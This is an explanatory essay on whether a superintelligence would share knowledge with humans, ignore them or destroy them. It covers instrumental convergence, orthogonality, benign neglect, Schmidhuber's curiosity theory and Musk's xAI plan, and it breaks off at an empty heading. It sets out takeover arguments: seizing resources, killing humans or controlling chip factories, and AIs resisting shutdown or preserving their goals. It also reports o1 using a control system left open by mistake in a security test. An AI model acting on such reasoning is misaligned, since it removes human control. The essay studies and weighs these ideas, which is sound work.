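# Would a superintelligent AI share what it knows with humans or ignore them?

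## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, but scientists, philosophers and novelists have argued for more than sixty years over how such a system would treat people. Much of the argument concerns knowledge. A machine that understood medicine, physics or its own workings far better than any human might explain its findings, sell them, or see no reason to share them.

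Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* compares the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest human to the gap between that human and a worm. It says a superintelligence could "treasure, tolerate, ignore, or eradicate us". People once asked how gods and angels might regard them. Humans would create a superintelligence themselves, however, so they might have some influence over what it wants.

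### Good's proviso and Lem's Golem

The statistician I. J. Good gave the question its modern form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, takes its account of the idea from him. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

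Writers who quote the passage usually drop the condition, as the technology site Gizmodo points out. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good tied human survival to the early construction of such a machine. Because of these omissions, readers miss that Good thought humanity needed the machine and that he made its safety depend on its telling people how to control it. The machine might have more reason to withhold that knowledge than any other, since anyone who had it could overrule the machine.

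In *Golem XIV*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a military supercomputer that outgrows its purpose and lectures to humans. According to a reader's review on Cannonball Read (2021), the story is framed as a foreword dated 2027, two lectures by Golem, including its last, and an afterword dated 2047. In the afterword, a scientist reports that Golem and another supercomputer, Annie, have somehow escaped their physical existence. Lem's official site, Lem.pl, calls this an "inexplicable departure from the human world". The reviewer had once read that superintelligence would bring humanity either immortality or annihilation, and had wondered why it would bother with either. In the reviewer's reading, Golem and Annie are indifferent to humans unless humans threaten them.

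Lem's novel separates things that Good's proviso treats as one. Golem tells people a great deal about their evolution and culture, much of it unflattering, but it does nothing for them and then stops speaking. Because the novel is fiction, it isn't evidence about real machines.

### Three meanings of "share"

Sharing can mean telling people what one knows, as a teacher does. Good's docile machine would share in this sense, and so would an AI that published the proof of a theorem or explained how a cell turns cancerous.

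An AI could also share its abilities by using them on people's behalf. It might design a drug and never explain why the drug works, and patients would still recover. Most hopes for advanced AI are of this kind, and they do not require anyone to understand the AI.

Sharing can also mean letting someone else know what an experience is like. An AI could do this only if it had experiences, which nobody has established, and it is also unclear whether anyone could trust its reports of them. Experience also bears on whether an AI could help people. One argument, published by Oxford University Press, is that a superintelligence could reliably benefit humans only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have a goal thwarted or a relationship go badly. A machine without any inner life could plainly do people good in cases its makers had foreseen, but the worry is that it might fail to do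 so in cases they had not.

### Five outcomes

How an AI treats people depends on more than whether it talks to them. Five outcomes cover most of what writers on the subject expect:

- The AI helps. It puts its knowledge or its abilities at people's disposal and asks for nothing in return.
- The AI bargains. It gives people something they want in exchange for something it wants, such as electricity, legal rights or a promise not to switch it off.
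- The AI leaves people alone. It goes about its own business, and humans stay alive and able to run their own affairs.
- The AI harms people as a side effect. It has nothing against them, but it covers farmland with solar panels or heats the atmosphere with its computers.
- The AI removes people deliberately, because they stand in its way or might do so later.

Indifference, in the sense of giving human welfare no weight, can lead to more than one of these. If the AI's projects never conflict with what humans need, the result is benign neglect, which leaves people alive and in charge of their own affairs. If the projects do conflict with those needs, the result is the solar panels on the farmland. Indifference could even lead to deliberate removal if people get in the way. Knowing only that an AI does not care about humans is therefore not enough to tell whether they would survive it.

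The outcomes can also occur together or one after another. An AI could answer every question truthfully and cure many diseases while taking over the power grid and the chip factories, until nobody could overrule it. Or it might bargain with humans while it needed their labour, then ignore them once robots did the work. Whether a superintelligence would share its knowledge is therefore a separate question from whether humans would keep control.

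### Goals, means and growth

Arguments about what an AI would do usually start from its goals. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. A chess program's terminal goal is to win, and protecting its queen is an instrumental goal because the queen helps it win.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. For example, a machine might be better at mathematics than anyone alive and care only about the number of paperclips in the world. An essay published by Oxford University Press traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs must fit the world but desires don't have to match anything outside themselves. On his view, learning more may show an agent how to get what it wants, but it gives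 the agent no reason to want something else. According to the essay, followers of Immanuel Kant disagree. They think some things are worth wanting and others are not, and that knowledge should lead rational beings to want similar things.

One reader of the essay objected that facts do change desires. Someone who wants a glass of gin and learns that it holds petrol no longer wants to drink it. The new fact removed an instrumental goal, drinking from that glass, but not the desire for gin behind it. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, which are wanted for their own sake, as gin is in this example. It is also a claim about what is possible, so it leaves open which goals a real AI would probably have.

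Lem reached a similar idea through fiction. In remarks on Lem.pl, he recalled concluding, while writing Golem's lecture, that a brain can be separated from a personality. Golem regards simulating any given character as a constraint on its mind. It also dismisses human emotional life as redundant, an opinion Lem said he did not share.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals would seek the same means, such as energy, computing power and safety from interference. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips would both do better with more computers and worse if somebody switched them off. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates the point with an alien device of unknown purpose. A person who found superconducting cables inside it could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing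 what the power was for.

Knowledge is one of these common means, since understanding the world helps an agent carry out almost any plan. Whatever its goals, a superintelligence therefore has a reason to learn, but this alone doesn't give it a reason to share what it knows.

An AI's growth is its gain in computing power, energy, materials or cognitive ability. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which each gain speeds up the next. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* asks how much more capable than humans AI systems can become, and how much time and how many resources that would take. Views vary on both questions, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that a fast leap is possible. Speed matters here because an AI that grew slowly would need human cooperation for longer, and people would have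 more time to notice what kind of AI it was.

### How present systems get their tendencies

These terms describe an idealised agent with a definite goal, but the AI systems people now use do not begin that way. A large language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict text and then train further to act as an assistant or agent. In the first stage, it might learn that "Paris" is the most likely continuation of "The capital of France is". Much of the later stage is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For example, if the people rating a model's answers favour honest admissions of ignorance, the model learns to admit ignorance more often.

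Training gives a language model dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations. For example, a model has a disposition to warn if it warns about a dangerous mixture of medicines both when the user wants health advice and when the user is plotting a detective novel. Nobody writes a terminal goal into the model. It is unclear when a set of dispositions amounts to a terminal goal, and arguments that assume terminal goals apply to language models only to the extent that their dispositions amount to such goals.

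### Predicting a smarter agent

An obvious objection to this question is that nobody can predict how a mind much better than their own would behave. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this objection early in his career, when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

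*Vingean uncertainty*, named after him, includes half of this. Anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers built it to play better than they could, so they could not predict its every move. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could expect it to beat weaker players. In this situation, an observer becomes less sure of the actions and more sure of the result.

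The article makes the idea precise with an imaginary rival, RandomBlue. Suppose an observer gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are twenty legal moves and the observer has no insight, each gets 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer's forecast is therefore identical for the two machines at every turn, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. This is possible only because the observer cannot calculate where all the sequences of moves lead. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably has a strength the observer missed.

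*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay from the online rationality collection Read the Sequences, gives a more everyday example. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport. To predict this, the visitor must know that the friend wants to get there and believe that the friend has the skill and local knowledge to do so.

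Both requirements limit what the chess example can show about superintelligence. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, but people disagree about what goal a future AI would have. Without knowing the goal, people can use the method only to make the weaker forecast of instrumental convergence, that the machine will probably gather energy and computing power for some purpose. Even if they knew the goal, they could not predict all the side effects. The visitor can foresee that the car will reach the airport but not which pedestrians it will splash on the way, and humans are in the pedestrians' position if the AI is indifferent to them. Unlike human society, noughts and crosses is so small and closed a domain that people already know the best play, and no intelligence can surprise them by improving on it.

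### Protector or successor

Since the goal is unknown, informed people make different assumptions about it. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examines how they do so, using the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with many leading figures in AI. The revised version covers episodes up to March 2026 and breaks each guest's statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning from premises to a conclusion. One question that emerged was whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. The researchers counted 20 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones. The arguments below come from that question and a related one, whether people can engineer an AI's motives.

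| Argument | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence whose goals do not fit human welfare eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| AI solves other threats to human survival, such as engineered pathogens | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| AI did not evolve, so it lacks the drives that would make it a threat | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
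| Genuine intelligence rules out single-minded, catastrophic goals | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| AI's indifference or curiosity protects humanity | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |

These numbers show which arguments one podcast's guests make, not which arguments are true. It is more useful to know where opponents start to disagree. Truong and colleagues compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting conclusions about existential risk and looked for the premises where each conflict began. Claims about causes made up 40.1 per cent of these starting points, compared with the 28.6 per cent expected from how often speakers make such claims. Forecasts made up 25.7 per cent, compared with an expected 10.7 per cent. Claims about present or past facts were well below their expected share, and value judgements were somewhat below theirs.

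The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy have a typical disagreement about whether superintelligence can be controlled, though both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards at each step, and sees no reason to build a desire to dominate into a machine. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a self-modifying system to a perpetual motion machine, and adds that extinction allows no second attempt.

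The speakers seem to agree less about values when the subject is machines succeeding humans. Four count it in AI's favour that machines could carry life or a human legacy to other planets even if biological humans died out. Two others also expect machines to outlast humans, and the study classes them as pessimists. All six make much the same forecast but disagree about whether it is good.

The study also gives some idea of what AI can now do in research. Two language models independently summarised the interviews, extracted the arguments and compared them, and a third model resolved discrepancies between their results. The researchers chose the question, rewrote the instructions through many rounds of testing and grouped the causal arguments by the questions they answer. Human coders checked samples of the output.

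## The view that it would ignore humans, with or without harming them

Writers who expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to humans disagree about what would happen next. Some expect it to kill everyone, though without malice. Others expect it to leave for space, or to do its own work while human life continues. Neither group has much reason to expect it to share its knowledge, because an AI that doesn't care about human welfare would gain nothing it values by teaching people.

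### How indifference could be fatal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the basis of the harmful version in 2008, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI built on it. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI's terminal goals are not about humans. Intelligence alone does not supply concern for people, so an AI will lack it unless its makers manage to put it there.
2. Extra energy, matter and security would serve almost any open-ended goal, meaning a goal that the AI could always achieve to a greater degree.
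3. Humans use energy and matter that the AI could use, and they threaten it because they could build a rival.
4. The AI therefore takes what humans need to live, or kills them, since their deaths cost it nothing it values.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. There is always another digit, and with more computers the AI could calculate it sooner. Bostrom thought that such an AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. Humans are certainly physical resources and might also be threats. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he writes that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

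An AI could harm humans without wanting their atoms in particular. Plants and animals hold chemical energy, and an AI with no use for them alive could burn them for fuel whenever this yielded more energy than it took. It could also capture so much sunlight that crops failed.

Humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which gives the first a separate motive to harm them. It might guard against a rival by watching every laboratory and chip factory indefinitely while clever people tried to outwit it, but supporters of the argument think it would find killing humans easier.

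This argument assumes that the AI would be completely indifferent to humans, and that assumption needs separate support. An AI that cared even slightly about people might use a small share of its resources to keep them alive.

### The case for benign neglect

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the neural networks behind much speech recognition and machine translation, thinks people have little to fear from an AI's lack of interest. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he argues that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because they can work or compete with them. Politicians are interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, so superintelligent AIs would be interested in each other. As an analogy, he says that humans are cleverer than ants but do not set out to kill them,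 and that all the ants on the planet still weigh about as much as all the people.

He also expects most AIs to go into space. He writes in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that space is hostile to humans but suits well-designed robots, and that it offers far more resources than the biosphere, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Some AIs would stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understood it. The rest would build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt and beyond, and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

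Examples from ecology also support this view. Humans and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer who meets a jellyfish swims away, and nobody has tried to wipe jellyfish out. Most people never think about plankton. Some dangerous neighbours are even useful. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. On this view, a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater capability would make it easier for the AI to exterminate humans but also easier to work around them, so capability alone does not determine which it would do.

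These comparisons make human survival look more likely than it may be. Humans leave a vast number of species alone mainly because they want little of what those species live on. Where humans do want it, as with rainforest land, their indifference has been deadly to them. Humans and an AI would both want electricity, land and metals. The number of horses also fell steeply once cars could do their work, although few people wished horses harm.

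One important difference between humans and ants is that humans might build a competitor to a superintelligence, while no ant colony can build a competitor to humanity. Road builders crush ant colonies every day without endangering ants as a whole. A human population in that position would survive but have little control over its own affairs.

Schmidhuber's forecast is not especially reassuring either, because he expects the AIs to "transform the solar system", which includes Earth. He does not expect humans to play a significant part in spreading intelligence through the universe, and he is content with that because he sees civilisation as one step towards greater complexity, not the last.

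### What it would cost to spare Earth's sunlight

Schmidhuber's "less than a billionth" is easy to check. Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth blocks as much of it as a flat disc with the planet's radius, *R*, would block, and the area of that disc is π*R*². Dividing the disc by the sphere gives the fraction that reaches Earth:

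π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If an AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere of solar collectors and left a gap so that Earth stayed in daylight, it would lose as much energy each year as the Sun gives off in about a seventieth of a second.

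Supporters of benign neglect argue that the AI would leave Earth its sunlight because it would hardly notice the loss. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts that the loss would be tiny but rejects the conclusion. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77.18. Nobody can count on getting $77 from Arnault merely because he can afford it. He would have to want to give it, and being rich does very little to make him want to.

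Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing their food would take much more light than this, because crops store only a small part of what falls on them.)

The comparison with Arnault is fair, within limits. An indifferent AI would leave a resource alone only if it wasn't worth the effort of taking. A collector placed between Earth and the Sun would catch as much light as any other of the same size at the same distance, and would take about as much effort to build. An AI that had already decided to cover the rest of the sphere would have no reason to leave that part open. A finished sphere inside Earth's orbit would have to give off the energy it absorbed as infrared heat,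 which might keep the planet warm but could not grow crops.

An AI that turned to space for resources might still threaten Earth's supply of sunlight. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that a computer's energy, most of which is locked up in its mass, limits how many calculations it can perform per second. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible might therefore want the Sun itself as raw material. Leaving a gap in its solar collectors would then not be enough to keep Earth lit, and the AI would have to leave the Sun alone or provide another source of light.

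### The years before it could leave

The sunlight calculation assumes an AI that can already use resources throughout the solar system. A real one would start on Earth, in data centres that run on human power grids, and would need mines, factories and rockets before it could build anything in space. During that period it would compete with people for land and electricity, so Earth's small share of the Sun's output would be a poor measure of how much the AI gave up by holding back.

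An AI could lose far more energy by delaying than by leaving Earth its sunlight. If it finished its Dyson sphere one second late, it would lose one second of the Sun's entire output, which is as much energy as Earth receives in about 70 years. If it finished a day late, it would lose as much as Earth receives in six million years. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would therefore have a strong reason not to slow its early construction for the sake of farmland or clean air. The expansion of the universe also carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that wanted to reach them would lose some by waiting.

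By the same calculation, a delay can look trivial, since the Sun should shine for roughly another five billion years and one day is less than a trillionth of that. Whether the AI would sacrifice people to save a day depends on whether it acts on differences that small, as it does with the sunlight.

Industrial heat would be a problem even if the AI never touched the Sun. Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount back to space. Nearly all the energy that industry uses becomes heat, which Earth must also radiate. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so to radiate an extra 10 per cent, Earth would have to warm by about 6°C, not counting further effects such as melting ice. That 10 per cent is 12,000 terawatts, about 600 times what humanity uses now. An industry running on nuclear or fossil power that started at today's human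 level and doubled every year would pass that point in less than ten years. Moving the factories into space would avoid the heating, but an indifferent AI would time the move to suit its machines, which can work in heat that ruins harvests.

The threat of a human-built rival is harder to judge. A superintelligence could design its own successors faster than people could, so by the time humans built a competitor, the AI might be too far ahead to worry. It could also close the chip factories and leave everybody alive. This would remove most of the danger, and the AI would lose much less than it would in a war, especially while it still needed people to keep the power on. People would no longer decide what they could build, though, so this would not be benign neglect. The possibility of a rival therefore gives the AI a good reason to control humans but a weaker reason to kill them.

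### Objections to instrumental convergence

The harmful version depends on a strong form of instrumental convergence. Several philosophers and researchers deny that anyone has shown that this form holds, though they reject different premises.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful AI systems will pursue goals in the way the argument for existential risk requires. That argument assumes something close to a utility maximiser, which scores every outcome and always acts to get the highest expected score. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. A thermostat also pushes a room towards 20°C, but it doesn't seek money or resources to do so better. Grace thinks many useful systems could lie between these extremes, reliably producing a result in familiar conditions without searching for strange new ways to get it. Customers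 might prefer such systems because they are more predictable. She adds that an agent needs long-term goals to have any use for a galaxy's resources. For example, a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time raising money for chess research.

How well this objection holds up over time depends on what developers build. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expects them to build increasingly goal-directed systems, because an AI that can carry out a complex plan by itself can replace human labour. Developers can already put a language model inside a program that turns a user's request into a plan, carries out the plan and revises it when something goes wrong.

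Gallow grants that the AI has goals and attacks the next step. Having power might help an agent, but this does not make it rational to pursue power. He would find a billion dollars useful and still has no intention of trying to earn it, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. To see what rationality alone predicts, he imagines a superintelligence whose desires somebody has picked at random from all possible desires. For any two actions, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. When he looks at larger sets of options and at sequences of choices, he finds only three general leanings:

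- The agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance. Gallow scores an action by squaring the probability of each possible result, adding the squares and taking the square root. A certain result scores 1, and four equally likely results score 0.5. Under one further assumption about how the desires vary, actions with higher scores are more often the best available.
- It leans towards actions that lead to further choices. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, with ten prizes in all. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits.
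- It often leans towards keeping its present desires, because an agent with new desires might choose something the present one dislikes.

None of Gallow's three leanings amounts to a drive for survival or resources. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if it survives, it gets the same choice again. Since playing opens up more choices, an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely to play. Killing humans might even reduce an AI's later choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. Gallow concludes that the leanings give some grounds for worry but do not make catastrophe the default outcome. They are also weak evidence about any particular AI, since developers do not pick desires at random, and he calls for research into the desires of real systems.

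Even the tendency towards fixed desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue any goal it holds. One reply in the online discussion of the paper is that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, since humans roughly do so and current AIs seem to as well. If so, these AIs would protect their goals because developers built them that way, whether or not rationality required it.

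Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the main gap in the argument that an AI would harm humans is how far it would go to gain power. He separates the claim that power would help agents reach most goals from the claim that most agents would pursue it. The argument needs a stronger claim than either, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Similarly, money is useful to almost everyone, and most people pursue some of it, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

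Thorstad tests this against the best-known attempt at a proof, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They measured an agent's power by how well it could do on average across many possible goals. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down for good or enter a room with three places and settle in whichever it likes best. If each of these four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1, shutting down is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the three places is worth 0.75. Only one agent in four would prefer to shut down. Their theorem generalises this example. For most ways of shuffling the values among the possible states, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

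Thorstad replies that the proof concerns avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without disempowering anybody. He also replaces the example's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge set of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. By the proof's reasoning, most agents should enter Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to remove. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the proof also fails to show that most agents would avoid shutdown. Besides, a real agent acts on its actual values, not a shuffled version of them.

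The Dreamland example is a good reason to distrust arguments that only count possibilities, but it does not show that a trained AI would be safe, because the AI's real values could still favour taking control.

Two other criticisms address the same gap. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might similarly want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. This reply assumes the AI has a little concern for others, so it also rejects complete indifference. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither existing account supports a dangerous form of convergence.

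Tarsney partly defends the thesis against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. On this definition, gaining options without losing any never leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. I. J. Good proved in 1966 that this holds for free information. But most real choices open some options and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which choice gives more power without knowing the agent's goals.

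The kind of power an agent wants depends on how many outcomes it would be happy with. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the rest. Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds nearly every outcome excellent. If such an agent dreads only one outcome, ruling it out guarantees an excellent result, while making another more likely leaves a 1 in 12 chance of disaster. A "hard to please" agent that wants only one outcome has a 1 in 4 chance of getting it by making it more likely, but only a 1 in 9 chance by ruling out another.

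AIs with different goals would agree that no position is better than absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts most about AIs with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to try. It predicts much less in a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope to control everything. The harmful version of the view usually assumes a single dominant AI, and his result supports it most in that case.

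### Whether a limited amount would be enough

The two versions of this view differ mainly on whether limited resources could satisfy the AI's goals. An AI that wanted to prove one particular theorem could stop when it had the proof, and might never need more than a few data centres. But if it wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, it would never have a reason to stop, and even Earth's small share of the sunlight would be worth taking.

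Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect the second kind. Companies train AIs to solve hard problems, and persistence helps. He cites a computer-security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but the program failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This shows that training can produce great persistence and unplanned shortcuts. It does not show that o1 had a goal without limit, because the task was over once it had the text.

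A limited goal may also be less limited than it looks. An AI that wanted to keep one theorem's proof safe forever could always add another backup or defence to make success slightly more certain. MIRI raises a related worry that an AI that accepts any result above some threshold might build a second AI that grabs everything, because that could be an easy way to pass the threshold. And if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, it would want all of the Sun's energy if more energy could always help it satisfy just one of them slightly better.

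For benign neglect to last, the AI would need goals it could finish, little interest in the very distant future, or an easy way to get what it wants without disturbing people. Schmidhuber expects many different AIs with partly conflicting goals, in intense competition. Competition might stop any one of them from seizing everything, but it would also favor those that grew fastest, and a single AI could use up the sunlight that the others had left. Companies may add to the pressure. Yudkowsky remarks that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another.

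## The view that curiosity would make it study humans and share what it learns

Schmidhuber thinks humans will fascinate AIs at first, though he expects the AIs to lose interest eventually. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, based a safety plan on a similar idea. Both argue that an AI that wanted to understand the world would also want to understand people, and would therefore have a reason to keep them alive.

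A curious AI might also tell people what it had learned, but that claim needs a separate argument, because an AI could study humans without telling them anything, as biologists do with bees.

Whether a curious AI would keep studying humans also depends on why it is curious. The blog post *Maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes valuing truth because it helps make predictions from valuing it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. Almost any superintelligence would be curious in the first way, since knowledge helps with almost any plan. It would study humans until it could predict them well enough for its purposes, and then stop. Schmidhuber and Musk have the second kind of curiosity in mind.

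### Compression progress

Since 1990, Schmidhuber has tried to define curiosity precisely enough to program it. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) starts from the observation that people can describe something more briefly when they understand it. A table of a falling apple's position at every moment is long, but anyone who knows Newton's law of gravity can work out most of its entries from a few numbers. Newton's law didn't explain some deviations in other observations. Einstein's general relativity explained many of them, which shortened the description again.

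The agent in this design stores everything it has observed. A program called a compressor describes the store in as few bits as it can, and the agent keeps trying to improve the compressor. After each improvement, it tests the old and new versions on the same data and receives a reward:

reward = *C*(old, *h*) − *C*(new, *h*)

Here *h* is the agent's whole history of observations, and *C* is the number of bits a compressor needs to describe it. The difference is the compression progress. Another part of the agent uses reinforcement learning to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the agent's life.

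Suppose the agent has 1,000 bits of data about the tides in a harbour. It notices that high water comes roughly every 12 hours and 25 minutes. This rule lets it describe the data in 900 bits, so it gets a reward of 100. Then it learns that the tides are higher around full and new moon, which shortens the description to 700 bits and gets it another 200. Once it has found every regularity in the tides, it gets no more reward for watching them.

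Studying a recording of random static brings no reward, because no amount of study will shorten its description. A robot facing a screen of white noise would therefore be bored, because it could never learn to predict what it sees. A robot in a permanently dark room would also be bored, because it can already predict everything it sees.

Schmidhuber's earliest curious agents did not have this protection against noise. In 1990 he rewarded them for prediction errors, assuming that an agent would learn most where it predicted worst. By 1991 he had pointed out that noise would keep attracting such an agent forever, because it never stops producing errors. The same problem appeared in 2018, when Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let an agent rewarded for prediction errors switch it to random channels. The agent then took much longer to learn its way to the goal.

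### How long people would stay interesting

The formula limits the total reward an agent can get from any fixed set of data. In the harbour example, the rewards of 100 and 200 add up to 300, the difference in length between the first description and the last. An agent can never get more than 1,000 bits of reward from 1,000 bits of data, however it divides up its learning. All the books, films and genomes that now exist can therefore provide only a limited amount of reward.

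Living people keep producing new data, which is the best reason this theory offers for keeping them alive. But the agent is rewarded for new data only if they contain regularities it doesn't already know. Once an AI could predict people as well as anything could, whatever they did next would be either something it expected or something it could only treat as noise.

Schmidhuber accepts that the interest would fade. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says AIs will be fascinated "as long as they don’t understand life and civilisation", but will later be much more interested in other AIs. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he adds that AI scientists will want to know how they emerged from human civilisation, though he guesses that only specialist "AI historians" will care about the details. Historians can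 work from records, so even a lasting interest in the past would not require living people.

According to the summary of podcaster Tim Scarfe's interview *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), Schmidhuber also expects AIs to want to protect life. Curiosity gives them a reason to protect it only while they can still learn from it.

Nobody knows how long that would be. Human culture changes, and people change their behaviour when they learn what others predict about them, so a civilisation may be much harder to exhaust than a harbour. But the agent in Schmidhuber's design also moves on from a subject it hasn't exhausted if it could make faster progress on something else for the same effort. Being interesting would therefore protect people only if studying them were more rewarding than the alternatives.

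### Musk's claim

Musk originally argued that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He preferred to make an AI curious rather than program morality into it, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

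Musk restated the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk said any AI with that aim "would want to see how humanity develops in the future". He added that he could not say an AI would necessarily follow that mission.

Patel replied that humans might be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would gain the AI only a tiny number of extra robots, much like the ones it already had, and that it would never find out how humanity would have developed. When Patel asked about human control, Musk said he didn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. His plan is for them to survive, whether or not they are in charge.

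Musk's answer does fill a gap in the case for benign neglect. Yudkowsky objected that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because it would give up little by doing so. A curious AI would have a reason to leave it, and since it would give up so little, even a mild interest in people might be enough.

The comparison with identical robots is the weak point. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why an AI that wanted variety would not make its robots different from each other. He also accuses Musk of confusing the goal of observing interesting things with the goal of understanding the universe. An AI that wanted to understand everything could most easily predict where humanity will go if humanity stopped developing.

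Zvi's second criticism applies only to some kinds of curiosity. An AI that wants to have complete knowledge can get closer to it by making the world simpler. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an extreme example in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), in which an AI destroys the solar system to be sure it knows every fact about it. An empty solar system would soon bore an AI that wants to keep gaining knowledge, so that AI has no such reason to destroy it. Schmidhuber's formula avoids this problem because compression progress measures gains in knowledge, but the formula has a different problem.

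### The seed objection

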